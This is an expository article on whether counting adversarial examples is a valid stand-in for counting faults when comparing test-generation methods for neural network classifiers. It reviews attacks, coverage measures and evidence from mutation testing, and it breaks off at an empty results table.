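# Adversarial Examples as a Stand-in for Bugs When Comparing Test-Generation Methods for Neural Networks

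## Faults, failures and adversarial examples in neural networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights until the network gives the right answers on a large set of examples. Since about 2017, software engineers have proposed many methods for automatically generating tests for neural networks. Comparing these methods requires some count of the bugs each one finds. A network has no faulty line of code to count, so many researchers have instead counted adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in a way that makes the network err.

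### Classifiers, tests and the oracle problem

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which assign each input, typically an image, one label from a fixed list. Sun, Huang and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer has one neuron per label, and the network chooses the label whose neuron has the largest value. The experiments repeatedly use three collections of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 categories).

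A test suite is a set of test inputs, and a test generator is a method that produces new inputs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), an early generator for neural networks, starts from an unlabelled image and changes the pixels step by step until several networks trained for the same task disagree about the result. At the same time, it tries to activate neurons that earlier inputs left inactive. *RobOT* (2021) lists DeepHunter and ADAPT as later generators of the same family.

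The tester still has to decide whether the network's output on a new input is right, using a rule called the test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, point out that nearly four decades of work on generating inputs had done nothing to settle what the outputs should be. A tester can check a payroll program against its specification, but a classifier usually has none, because people train a network when they cannot write down the rule it should follow. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, call this a particularly pernicious case of the oracle problem and quote an old remark by Davis and Weyuker that nobody would need to write such programs "if the correct answer were known".

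People can label the new inputs by hand, but a generator may produce thousands, and some are hard even for experts to label. Pei and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a security professional often cannot classify a file without running it. They avoid hand labelling by comparing the labels that different networks give the same input. If two networks label an image differently, at least one of them is wrong. This method does not show which one, and it misses every input on which all the networks make the same mistake.

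### Failure and fault

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, supply the vocabulary that most software engineers use. A failure is an event: the system delivers something other than correct service. A fault is the cause behind it, or in their careful wording the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the incorrect internal state that can lead to a failure. A fault can also lie dormant, doing no harm until some input activates it. (They call the incorrect internal state an "error". Machine-learning researchers use that word for a wrong output, and a natural error is an unaltered, real input that the network gets wrong.)

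A program works out the day of the week by counting forward from 1 January 2000, and it treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. Its answers are correct until 1 March 2100, when they become one day off because 2100 is not a leap year. A tester who tries every remaining date that year will record 306 failures. All of them come from one fault, on one line, and correcting that line removes them all, so the tester would be said to have found one bug.

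Matching failures to faults is much harder in a trained network. A network's code is short and mostly generic, and it multiplies and adds whatever weights it receives. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the networks they tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. When a network mistakes a 3 for an 8, every statement has normally done what its programmer intended. The mistake comes from the joint effect of thousands or millions of weights, and no single weight is wrong in the way the leap-year rule is.

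Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, name incorrect training data, incomplete training data and a badly set up training procedure as causes of a neural network's errors. Zhang and colleagues add the software library on which the training runs, and note that low accuracy typically results from several of these causes together. It is difficult to trace a particular wrong output to a particular cause. An engineer who suspects that the training data lack slanted 3s can add some and retrain, but retraining changes all the weights at once, so unrelated failures may disappear and new ones may appear.

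Zhang and colleagues use "bug" in two senses. They first use it for the difference between a system's existing and required behaviour, which is a failure. A few lines later, they formally define an ML bug as an imperfection that *causes* such a difference, which is a fault. In ordinary software this inconsistency would be harmless, because a debugger soon sorts the failures by cause. In a neural network, a thousand wrong outputs might come from one gap in the data or from several hundred unrelated weaknesses, and the count alone is not enough to tell which. Pei and colleagues recognised early that a generator that only maximises disagreements between networks might keep finding manifestations of the same root cause.

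### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example gets round the lack of an oracle by staying close to an input whose label is already known. Sun and colleagues state the idea formally. Let x be an input from the training or validation data, with its label, and let x' be another input. Fix a distance and an upper bound b. The two form an adversarial example if

||x − x'|| ≤ b, and the network assigns different labels to x and x'.

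The bound b is the perturbation budget. The definition is based on the assumption that a change smaller than b should not alter the correct label. If that holds and the network gives x and x' different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so the tester has found a failure without anyone inspecting the image. Researchers usually start from an x that the network classifies correctly, so the wrong label must be the one for x'.

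Everything therefore hangs on b and on the distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three distances in common use:

- L0 counts how many pixels have changed, by however much.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, which stays small when many pixels change a little.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 0.1 lets every pixel move by up to 0.1.

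They add that none of the three perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. Sun and colleagues likewise treat the choice of b as specific to the problem. Strictly speaking, two studies that use different values of b count different things.

### Three attacks

An attack is an algorithm built only to find adversarial examples. The simplest of the well-known ones is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training uses a loss, a number L that is large when the network is wrong about an input x with true label y. The gradient of L with respect to x shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

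x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the weights. This costs one gradient computation. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, it made a simple classifier wrong on 99.9% of the test images.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small FGSM steps and moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. They often start from a random point near x and repeat the procedure from other points. When they restarted it 100,000 times around each of a handful of images, the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

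The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the question round. FGSM and PGD fix a budget and look for the most damaging change within it, whereas Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label. They minimise

||δ|| + c · f(x + δ),

where f falls to zero or below exactly when the network gives the chosen label, and c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. A search over c is part of the attack. In their comparison of possible choices for f they tried 20 values of c per image with 10,000 optimisation steps for each value, which gives an idea of the expense. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the trade in those terms, with Carlini-Wagner as generally the more powerful attack and FGSM as the cheaper one.

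The number of adversarial examples found depends greatly on the strength of the attack. A defence called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then attacked networks trained this way and succeeded on every image. The earlier attacks had missed adversarial examples that already existed, so the 0.5% reflected the limits of those attacks more than the robustness of the networks.

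A case small enough to work by hand shows what FGSM does. Suppose a classifier has three inputs and weights (2, −1, 1), and answers "A" if the weighted sum is positive and "B" if it is negative. For the input (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) the score is

2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3,

so the answer is A. Suppose that A is right. Raising the score lowers the loss, so the harmful direction is against the sign of each weight: down for the first input, up for the second, down for the third. A step of 0.1 gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.0), with the score

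2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.0 = −0.1,

and the answer flips to B. The score fell by 0.4, which is the step size times the sum of the absolute weights (0.1 × 4). Any step larger than 0.075 would have been enough.

The direction of the step matters, because only this one of the eight ways to move all three inputs up or down by 0.1 changes the answer. The number of inputs matters as well. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that the effect of such a step grows with the number of inputs, while the largest change to any one of them stays the same. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. With weights of the same average size as in the example, a score of 0.3 would flip after a step of less than 0.0003 per pixel, far too little for anyone to notice. We assumed that (0.2, 0.5, 0.0) still belongs to class A, but we cannot tell from the arithmetic whether it does. Every adversarial example depends on the same assumption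 that the changed input keeps its original class.

Attacks and test generators both alter existing inputs, often by following gradients, and *RobOT* notes that several studies use the attacks FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner to produce test cases. The main difference is that a test generator usually has an aim besides making the network fail, most often raising a coverage measure.

### Coverage measures and mutants

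Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of a program their tests exercise, for instance the share of statements that run at least once. A single input can run all of a neural network's code, so researchers have looked for something inside the network to count instead. Four such measures are common.

*Neuron coverage*, which Pei and colleagues introduced, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the test suite. According to Sun and colleagues, a few ordinary training images can bring it to 100%.

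Ma and colleagues use a finer measure, *k-multisection coverage*. They divide the range between each neuron's lowest and highest outputs on the training data into k equal sections, then report the share of all sections that the test suite reaches.

*Boundary coverage*, also theirs, is the share of out-of-range regions that the test suite reaches. Each neuron has two such regions, one above its highest training output and one below its lowest.

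Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced *surprise coverage* in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. They define a test input's surprise as the difference between its pattern of neuron outputs and the patterns for the training data. To compute surprise coverage, they divide the scale of surprise, up to a chosen limit, into equal buckets and take the share of buckets that contain at least one test input.

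Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, and three tests produce outputs of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron counts as covered. With k = 10, two of its ten sections are covered, because 0.12 and 0.15 fall into the same one. Its two boundary regions remain uncovered because no output is below 0 or above 1. On a real network, the measures can differ widely for the same test suite. When Ma and colleagues ran the 10,000 standard MNIST test images through a small network called LeNet-5, the images covered 68.5% of the sections (with k = 1,000) but only 8.6% of the boundary regions. None of the four measures takes into account whether the network's answers are right, so experiments are needed to establish whether high coverage is linked to finding many faults.

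Testers of ordinary software can also judge a test suite by planting faults in the program. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change, say "age > 18" where the original has "age ≥ 18". A suite kills the mutant if at least one test gives a different result on the copy than on the original. Here, only a test with an age of exactly 18 can kill it. The tester makes many mutants, and the suite's score is the share it kills. Some mutants behave like the original on every input, and the tester has to exclude them from the total, which can be tedious. The great advantage of this method is that the tester knows how many faults there are and where each one is. Mutants of neural networks exist too, though it is less obvious what a small change to a network should be.

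### What a proxy has to get right

Adversarial examples are an easily counted proxy for faults, but they do not match faults one for one. This mismatch may not matter when comparing methods. Deciding whether a network is safe to release requires a rough estimate of how many faults remain, but choosing between test generators only requires ranking them by how many faults they find. Adversarial examples can provide that ranking if, whenever method A finds more faults than method B, A also finds more adversarial examples.

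Suppose three generators find 12, 8 and 3 faults, and produce 900, 500 and 100 adversarial examples. The adversarial example counts are far too high to estimate the number of faults, but they rank the generators correctly. If the counts were 500, 900 and 100, the second generator would wrongly rank first. Inflated counts distort the comparison only when they favor one method more than the others, for example because it produces many variations on a single weakness, or because it alters inputs in a way that resembles an attack.

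The condition is hard to check because doing so requires the true order of the methods, and researchers use a proxy because they lack that order. They have sometimes assumed an order instead. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examine a study whose designers ranked test suites in advance by presumed diversity, then judged coverage measures by whether they reproduced that ranking. Kim and colleagues object that coverage is not the same as diversity, so the assumed order does not always hold. The same objection would apply to testing adversarial examples against any ranking based on a guess. A sound check needs at least some networks whose faults are known independently.

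## Why adversarial examples came to be counted as bugs

Software engineers still compare coverage measures for neural networks "in the absence of definitive ground truth", as Kim and colleagues observed in 2026. They have no agreed list of a network's faults to check their results against. They came to use adversarial examples instead, largely because a program can find and judge thousands of them without human help. In some applications, adversarial examples are also dangerous in their own right.

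### A label that costs nothing

Sun and colleagues write F for an ideal classifier with perfect perception and F̂ for the network that approximates it. Checking directly that F̂(x) = F(x) would bring back the hand labelling, so they settle for a "pragmatic compromise", the following test oracle:

Let X be a finite set of correctly labelled inputs. A test x′ passes if some x in X is close to x′ and F̂(x′) = F̂(x).

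"Close" normally means within the perturbation budget, so the oracle uses the definition of an adversarial example as the rule for passing or failing a test. Without it, a person who needs two seconds per image would take about 56 hours to label 100,000 generated tests. That person would also have to label new tests for each network, because attacks and most generators tailor their inputs to the network under test. Ma and colleagues show one attack altering the same handwritten 7 differently for each of three networks.

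The oracle also needs only one network. Pei and colleagues' method looks for disagreements between networks, so it needs at least two trained separately for the same task, and many development teams have only their own.

The oracle compares two outputs of the network and never uses the label, so it passes every unaltered image from X, even one the network misclassifies, and misses natural errors. It also cannot determine whether the network is right on an input that resembles nothing in X, such as a familiar object photographed from a new angle. And it works only if the altered image keeps its label, which is why Pei and colleagues object that attacks must either be limited to tiny changes or rely on manual checks.

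### Too few natural errors

An accurate network leaves a tester with little to count. If it gets 99% of 10,000 test images right, the number of natural errors is

10,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 100.

The three MNIST networks that Pei and colleagues tested had accuracies of 98.33%, 98.59% and 98.96%, which come to 167, 141 and 104 errors on the test set. Researchers cannot use these errors to compare test generators, since running the test set once finds them all. Finding another 100 would require roughly 10,000 new labeled images.

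Small counts are also noisy. Suppose two methods each select 500 images from a large pool and catch, on average, 5 and 6 natural errors. Each count typically varies by about 2 in either direction, so the worse method will come out ahead in about one comparison in three. Now suppose that 30% of one method's tests are adversarial examples and 36% of the other's, which is the same relative difference. The expected counts are 150 and 180, each typically varies by about 10, and the worse method comes out ahead only about one time in fifty.

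This is probably the best practical argument for the proxy, though the calculation assumes that tests are independent. If a generator makes fifty variants of one image, they may all fail together, and 180 failures would then provide much less information than 180 independent ones.

Adversarial examples are plentiful. Ma and colleagues ran four attacks on each of their MNIST networks, and each attack produced a set of altered images as large as the original test set. That makes 40,000 new inputs per network, compared with one or two hundred natural errors.

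### Almost any network will do

Gradient-based attacks need access to the weights and a network whose output changes smoothly enough for the gradient to be informative, as it does in most commonly used networks. The tester does not need to know how the network was trained or what might be wrong with it. Planting a fault, by contrast, requires someone to decide what a realistic fault looks like.

The computation also takes little time. Pei and colleagues estimate that training VGG-16, a large ImageNet classifier, takes up to seven days on one graphics card, whereas running it on one image and computing the gradient takes about 120 milliseconds. The same card could do this about five million times in seven days. Researchers can download networks that others have trained and compare methods on a wide range of them. Ma and colleagues ran four attacks on networks ranging from 52 to 94,059 neurons,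 except that they could not get JSMA, which changes a small number of influential pixels, to run on the two ImageNet networks.

### Security and safety

Apart from convenience, another argument for counting adversarial examples as bugs is that some would do real damage, whatever else they may indicate about the network.

Adversarial examples are most clearly bugs when an attacker could exploit them. Pei and colleagues tested networks that detect malicious Android apps. Their generator, DeepXplore, could only add entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, so that the app would keep working. Starting from 2,000 apps, it produced 2,000 inputs per network on which the networks disagreed, including malware that a network classified as harmless. A criminal could make the same edits, so a malware detector needs to resist small deliberate changes.

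Small changes can also be dangerous when nobody intends them. In another of their experiments, a steering network correctly turned left on one image of a road, then turned right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. A passing cloud could have the same effect. Ma and colleagues conclude that any system that passes systematic testing should withstand all types of attack "to some extent". Sun and colleagues, some of them from the British defence laboratory Dstl, expected their measurements to contribute to safety cases, the documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

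How much weight this deserves depends on the application and the kind of change. Pei and colleagues darkened the road image by changing all pixels by the same amount, roughly as a change in the light does. FGSM and PGD use the gradient to choose a direction for each pixel separately, whereas the effects of weather don't depend on the network's gradient. The safety argument therefore supports counting failures under realistic changes more than counting the output of the standard attacks. The security argument supports both, but only where an attacker can alter the input and has something to gain, which is unlikely for a network that sorts holiday photographs.

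### From baseline to yardstick

The practice of counting adversarial examples grew out of work that was rather critical of them. When Pei and colleagues evaluated DeepXplore in 2017, they counted inputs on which several networks disagreed and used adversarial examples only as a baseline. DeepXplore's inputs covered on average 33.2% more neurons than the same number of adversarial examples and 34.4% more than the same number of randomly chosen test images, so adversarial examples covered barely more neurons than ordinary images did. Pei and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples demonstrate one type of erroneous behaviour and miss others.

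The DeepXplore paper also warned against relying on a raw count of failures, because many may share one root cause. Its own experiment compared DeepXplore with and without its second aim, activating new neurons, three times on 2,000 MNIST images. Adding that aim reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680, and from 734 to 658. Ranking the two versions by failures found would therefore have favored the one that did not try to activate new neurons.

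Pei and colleagues preferred the other version because its failures were more diverse. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because they measured diversity as the average distance between each generated image and its original. A hundred images could all move a long way from their originals in the same direction and expose a single weakness.

Despite the warning, later researchers could easily take a raw count from DeepXplore. Its headline result was "thousands of erroneous behaviors", and its main table gave the number of disagreements found for each network. DeepXplore also searched by following gradients, as attacks do, which made it easy to judge such generators by adversarial examples, the output of attacks.

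Ma and colleagues took that step in 2018. They compared the erroneous behaviour of networks to logic bugs in ordinary software, and used attacks to generate the bugs. Coverage generally rose when they added each set of attacked images to the original test set. Since the adversarial data "reveal defects", they inferred that a test suite with higher coverage has a better chance of detecting defects, which assumes that a set containing many failures also contains many faults.

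By 2019, Sun and colleagues could call the ability to find adversarial examples "the usual metric" for judging methods based on gradient search. They used this metric themselves but were unusually open about substituting adversarial examples for bugs. In their abstract, they describe the ability to find bugs as "proxied using adversarial examples" and a correlation with what they call functional coverage.

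They included the second yardstick because they had a reservation about the first. They call it "well-known" that test suites focused on adversarial examples are not effective for assessing a network's functional properties, meaning whether it can do the various parts of its task. They cite nothing in support, though the claim undermines much of the practice they had just followed. So they fed a network images of the digit 0 only, then of 0 and 1, and so on up to all ten digits, and checked whether coverage rose in step with the number of digits. Their own measure did, but neuron coverage did not. The experiment does not use failures, so it tests the coverage measures but leaves open whether adversarial examples are a good proxy for bugs.

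### Being a bug and standing for one

Sun and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a notable case of the "bugs" that networks have in their introduction, but as a proxy for bugs in their abstract. These are different claims, and although both may be true, each needs its own evidence.

The claim that an adversarial example *is* a bug means that it violates a requirement that the network give the same answer to a labelled input and to everything within the perturbation budget of it. Anyone who makes the claim must show that the network ought to meet this requirement, for instance because attackers can alter its inputs, and that the altered input keeps its original label. They do not need to show that adversarial examples have any connection with natural errors, because a single genuine counterexample proves that the network breaks the requirement.

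This claim supports counting adversarial examples less than one might expect. The requirement is a single statement, and a thousand counterexamples violate it no more than one does. Counting the labelled images around which the requirement fails would make more sense, but that count cannot exceed the size of X, and a strong attack may reach this limit on an undefended network. If the tester cares about robustness, a test generator also has to compete with adversarial attacks, which are designed solely to find such failures.

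To say that adversarial examples *stand for* bugs is to make a prediction about something else: that a method which finds more of them will also find more of the network's other faults. The idea is not far-fetched. A gap in the training data may leave the border between two classes in the wrong place, and an attack that pushes an image across that border may reveal the mistake. But it is easy to think of cases where the prediction fails. Suppose that a bank trains a digit reader in a country where people write 7 without a bar, and then uses it where people cross their sevens. The missing sevens are a fault in the training data and will cause natural errors. Drawing the bar means turning perhaps ten pixels from blank to full ink, a change of 1.0 in each. An attack with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can never do that. It may still find thousands of adversarial examples around the uncrossed sevens, every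 one of them a violation of the robustness requirement, without coming any closer to the missing bar. (An L0 budget of ten pixels would allow the bar, so the choice of distance affects which faults an attack can reach.)

Checking whether the prediction holds requires an experiment, not arguments about security. Researchers would need to take networks with known faults, run several test suites on each, and count both the adversarial examples and the faults that each suite finds.

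Pei and colleagues came closest to this in an experiment on corrupted training data. They trained one copy of LeNet-5 on the normal MNIST images and another on a version with 30% of the nines labelled as 1. DeepXplore then generated images that the clean network classified as 9 and the corrupted one as 1. By looking for the training images most similar to these, they correctly identified 95.6% of the mislabelled nines. The generated failures thus led back to a fault they had planted. However, they had a clean network for comparison and knew which two digits to examine. The failures were also disagreements between networks, and the experiment used only one generator, so it does not show whether a count of adversarial examples would rank several generators correctly.

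Another experiment in the DeepXplore paper is weak evidence against using adversarial examples as a proxy for bugs. The researchers added 100 generated inputs to the training data of three MNIST networks and trained the networks further. The average gain in accuracy was 1–3% greater with inputs from DeepXplore than with the same number of adversarial examples or random images. If adversarial examples represented a network's other faults especially well, one might have expected training on them to improve accuracy more.

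### How software engineers checked mutants

Testers of ordinary software had faced a similar question about mutants and took a long time to examine it properly. The assumption that tests which catch small artificial faults also catch complex ones goes back at least to 1978. Mutants were already in common use when Andrews (2005) compared them with known faults and found the two similar, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. Only one program in that comparison contained real faults, and it had 38.

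Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, carried out a much larger check. They state that mutants can replace real faults in research only if a test suite's score on mutants correlates with its ability to detect real faults. To test for this correlation, they searched the histories of five open-source Java programs, 321,000 lines in total, for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They discarded every fault that they could not reproduce with a test or separate from unrelated edits, leaving 357 of 1,179 candidates. For each remaining fault, they had two versions of the program that differed only in the fix.

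They then compared pairs of test suites in which one suite missed the fault and the other had one new or improved test that exposed it. If mutants are a good substitute, the better suite should also kill more of them. It did so in 362 of 480 pairs (75%), partly because it ran more of the program. Among the 258 pairs where statement coverage did not increase, the better suite killed more mutants in only 59%.

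Just and colleagues also generated over 35,000 test suites automatically. They measured how often a suite that detected a given fault had a higher mutation score than one that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. The averages for the five programs were between 66% and 81%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They concluded that researchers can substitute mutants for real faults when comparing test suites. However, for 95 of the 357 faults, the test that exposed the fault killed no additional mutants. Better rules for making mutants might help with 32 of these. The other 63 were mostly faults, such as a wrongly designed algorithm, that don't resemble any small edit to a correct program.

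Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), however, pointed out in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that Just and colleagues had not controlled for the size of the test suites. A larger suite kills more mutants and finds more faults just because it has more tests. When Papadakis and colleagues controlled for size, the correlation became weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, and the rest added noise to the score. Yet the suites with the highest mutation scores still found significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. Mutants were thus a good target for improving a test suite but much less reliable for predicting how many faults a suite would find. The same could easily be true of adversarial examples.

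In the three papers that established the use of adversarial examples, Pei, Ma, Sun and their colleagues made no comparable check of whether test suites that find more adversarial examples also find more independently known faults. Using adversarial examples as a stand-in for bugs is also bolder than using mutants, because a mutant is at least a fault, while an adversarial example is only a failure.

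The study by Just and colleagues is hard to repeat for neural networks because it depended on pairs of Java program versions that differed by a single fix, and retraining a network changes all its weights. The clean and corrupted copies of LeNet-5 are the nearest equivalent, although two networks trained separately will also disagree for reasons unrelated to the mislabelled nines. With enough such pairs, covering different kinds of fault, researchers could give every method the same number of tests and see whether the methods that find more adversarial examples also expose more of the known faults.

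## Scoring a test generator by the adversarial examples it finds

Researchers who compare test generators without a list of known faults mostly follow the same steps. They choose trained networks and labelled seed inputs, and limit how far a generator may change each seed and how long it may run. They then run each generator and use an oracle to identify which tests fail. Finally, they report the number of adversarial examples, their share among the tests, or their distance from the seeds. The choice made at each step can change which generator ranks first.

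The experiments of Sun and colleagues are a good case to follow, because they cover three datasets and include distances as well as rates. They proposed a stricter measure than neuron coverage, modelled on a rule from avionics that tests must show each condition in a program's decision affecting the outcome on its own. In a network, they treat a neuron as the decision and each neuron in the layer before it as a condition. *Sign-sign coverage* is the share of such pairs for which the test suite contains two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that meet three requirements:

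- the condition neuron is active on one input and inactive on the other;
- every other neuron in its layer keeps its state;
- the decision neuron is active on one input and inactive on the other.

Value-sign, sign-value and value-value coverage are variants in which one or both neurons must change their output by a chosen amount instead of switching on or off.

The generator takes an image from the dataset as x₁ and searches for a suitable x₂. For small networks it uses linear programming, which finds the x₂ with the smallest L∞ distance from x₁. For large networks it starts from an FGSM step, follows the gradient, and moves back towards x₁ when too many other neurons have switched. The pair counts as an adversarial example if the network labels x₁ and x₂ differently.

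### Networks and seeds

Sun and colleagues trained ten fully connected MNIST networks with three to five hidden layers, each at least 97% accurate. The share of tests that were adversarial examples varied widely:

| Measure guiding the tests | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Mean of ten networks | Networks on which it ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 5.8% | 18.9% | 9.8% | 3 |
| Value-sign | 5.0% | 15.8% | 8.3% | 2 |
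| Sign-value | 2.4% | 6.7% | 4.2% | 0 |
| Value-value | 4.5% | 21.1% | 10.2% | 5 |

The ranking changes from one network to the next, even though the networks are of the same type and were trained on the same data. The sign-sign tests beat the value-value tests by 12.0% to 6.7% on one network and lost by 8.8% to 12.0% on another. Depending on which network was tested, any of three measures could have ranked first.

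On CIFAR-10, an average of 84.36% of the sign-sign tests were adversarial examples, compared with 10.5% to 14.6% on ImageNet. The network changed along with the dataset, and the MNIST experiments also used a different search method, so these results don't show that sign-sign coverage works best on small colour pictures. Rates like these are useful for ranking generators only when the generators ran on the same network.

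More recent work has the same difficulty. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports more adversarial examples on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 network than on MNIST networks, and relatively few on VGG networks. Tests guided by k-multisection coverage produced more adversarial examples than tests guided by boundary coverage on most, but not all, of the networks.

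The seeds matter for a similar reason. In the earlier three-input classifier, a seed with a score of 0.3 changes label after a step of 0.075, but a seed with a score of 0.1 needs a step of only 0.025. *RobOT* notes that strong tests are easier to generate around seeds on which the network generalises badly. A generator that can return to such seeds repeatedly will outscore one limited to a fixed list. A fair comparison therefore gives every generator the same seeds. Reporting how many different seeds led to a failure also helps.

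### Two budgets

Changing only the perturbation budget can reverse a ranking. For example, generator A might make a network fail on 40% of the seeds with changes of up to 0.1 and on 50% with changes of up to 0.3, while generator B makes it fail on 20% and 90%. Both rankings are correct, but readers of a paper that reports only one budget would see only one of them. Sun and colleagues ran FGSM with four step sizes between 0.01 and 0.2 in one experiment, and researchers could similarly test every generator they compare at several budgets.

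The computing budget is harder to equalise. If every generator has to produce the same number of tests, the score doesn't reflect how slow each one is. On one of the ten MNIST networks, a single call to the linear programming solver took between 0.58 and 0.91 seconds on average, depending on the layer. That network has about 13,300 pairs of neurons to cover, so at one call per pair, covering them all would take nearly three hours on the laptop that Sun and colleagues used. FGSM computes a single gradient per image, which takes a tiny fraction of a second on a network of this size.

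If every generator gets the same amount of time rather than the same number of tests, the score reflects speed, but also how well each generator is programmed. A generator can also use its time to make hundreds of near-identical variants of one successful test. It is probably better to report results for both equal time and an equal number of tests.

### Counts, rates and distances

A raw count of adversarial examples grows with the number of tests, so many researchers prefer a rate, which depends on the choice of denominator. Sun and colleagues divide the number of adversarial examples by the number of test pairs in the suite. Their gradient search stops after a limited number of steps and returns nothing if it has not found a suitable pair, so failed searches do not lower the rate. An attack usually gets one attempt per seed, and every failed attempt lowers its success rate. Comparing the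 two percentages directly would therefore favour the generator.

Average distance has a different weakness, which is that it includes only successes. Sun and colleagues regard an adversarial example as better the closer it is to its original, which is reasonable for a single example. But a generator that succeeds on only the easiest tenth of the seeds will have a smaller average distance than one that also succeeds on the difficult seeds, and so will score better.

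In the ImageNet experiments, rate and distance lead to opposite conclusions. Sun and colleagues tested VGG-16, using groups of neurons instead of single neurons as conditions. They sampled 2,000 pairs and limited each group to 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of its layer, which gave suites with 10.5%, 13.6% and 14.6% adversarial examples. The share rose to 22.7% with a version of sign-value coverage that requires the decision neuron to exceed its highest output on the training data, as in boundary coverage.

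The higher rate came with much larger changes to the images. The mean L∞ distance was 3.49, with a standard deviation of 3.88, while the averages for the sign-sign tests were all below 0.25. Sun and colleagues explain that a neuron reaches such extreme outputs only when the input changes substantially. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes the same link for FGSM. Because FGSM does not minimize its changes, its inputs tend to lie farther from the originals than those of other attacks, and they reach out-of-range regions more easily.

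A larger change is more likely to alter the label whatever the coverage measure, so the boundary tests had an advantage unrelated to boundaries. Sun and colleagues left the upper bound b open and reported distances instead, so a change of 3.49 counts as much as one of 0.1. If b were set just high enough to admit all the sign-sign examples, and fewer than 64% of the boundary tests' adversarial examples fell within it, the boundary tests would lose their lead over the 14.6% suite. The mean and standard deviation alone are not enough to determine whether at least 64% would.

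The boundary tests also allowed larger groups of neurons, up to 10% of a layer, which is ten times the largest size in the sign-sign tests. Within the sign-sign tests, larger groups came with higher rates and larger changes, so group size alone could explain part of the difference. Crediting the boundary condition with the 22.7% would require running both kinds of test with the same group size and the same b.

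The comparison fails because the budgets were unequal, even if every boundary test was a recognisable image. An average change of 3.49 is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the scale must have been wider. If it was the common scale from 0 to 255, the average change was less than 1.5% of the range and probably hard to see.

### Running an attack instead

If test generators are scored by the adversarial examples they find, it is not obvious why anyone should use one instead of an attack. Sun and colleagues used an attack, FGSM, to check one of their own results. They compared two convolutional MNIST networks, one with 14,208 hidden neurons and one with 1,536. Among the sign-sign tests, 1.6% were adversarial examples for the large network and 7.6% for the small one. FGSM ranked the two networks in the same order, so it would have been enough for choosing between them.

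According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), attacks such as FGSM can also produce tests that satisfy simple coverage measures, including neuron coverage and surprise coverage. More elaborate search methods are worthwhile only for more demanding measures.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, accept the consequence. They argue that testing a classifier has one precise goal, to find inputs that it misclassifies, and that testers should pursue this goal directly instead of hoping that diverse inputs will reach it. One of their scores for a changed input x′ is the margin

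max over j ≠ i of (fⱼ(x′) − fᵢ(x′)),

where i is the correct label and fⱼ is the network's output for label j. They show that PGD is a special case of their approach, restricted to small changes. In experiments on four datasets, inputs that ranked high on their scores consistently caused misclassifications, while inputs that ranked high on diversity barely did when the changes were small.

Part of that success follows from the definition. The margin is positive exactly when the network scores a wrong label above the correct one, so sorting tests by margin puts the failures first. Wang and colleagues also estimate the margin from the gradient without running the network on x′, and in that case the result is a real prediction. The argument also depends on treating all misclassifications as equally valuable, even when many of them come from the same fault.

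Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared a test generator, DeepHunter, with an attack, PGD, in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. DeepHunter changes an image's brightness, contrast, blur or noise, or shifts, scales, shears or rotates it, and uses coverage to guide the search. Each method produced 1,000 images for each of eight networks, three of which read house numbers from the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) dataset.

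| Network | DeepHunter: misclassified | PGD: misclassified | DeepHunter: mean L∞ | PGD: mean L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
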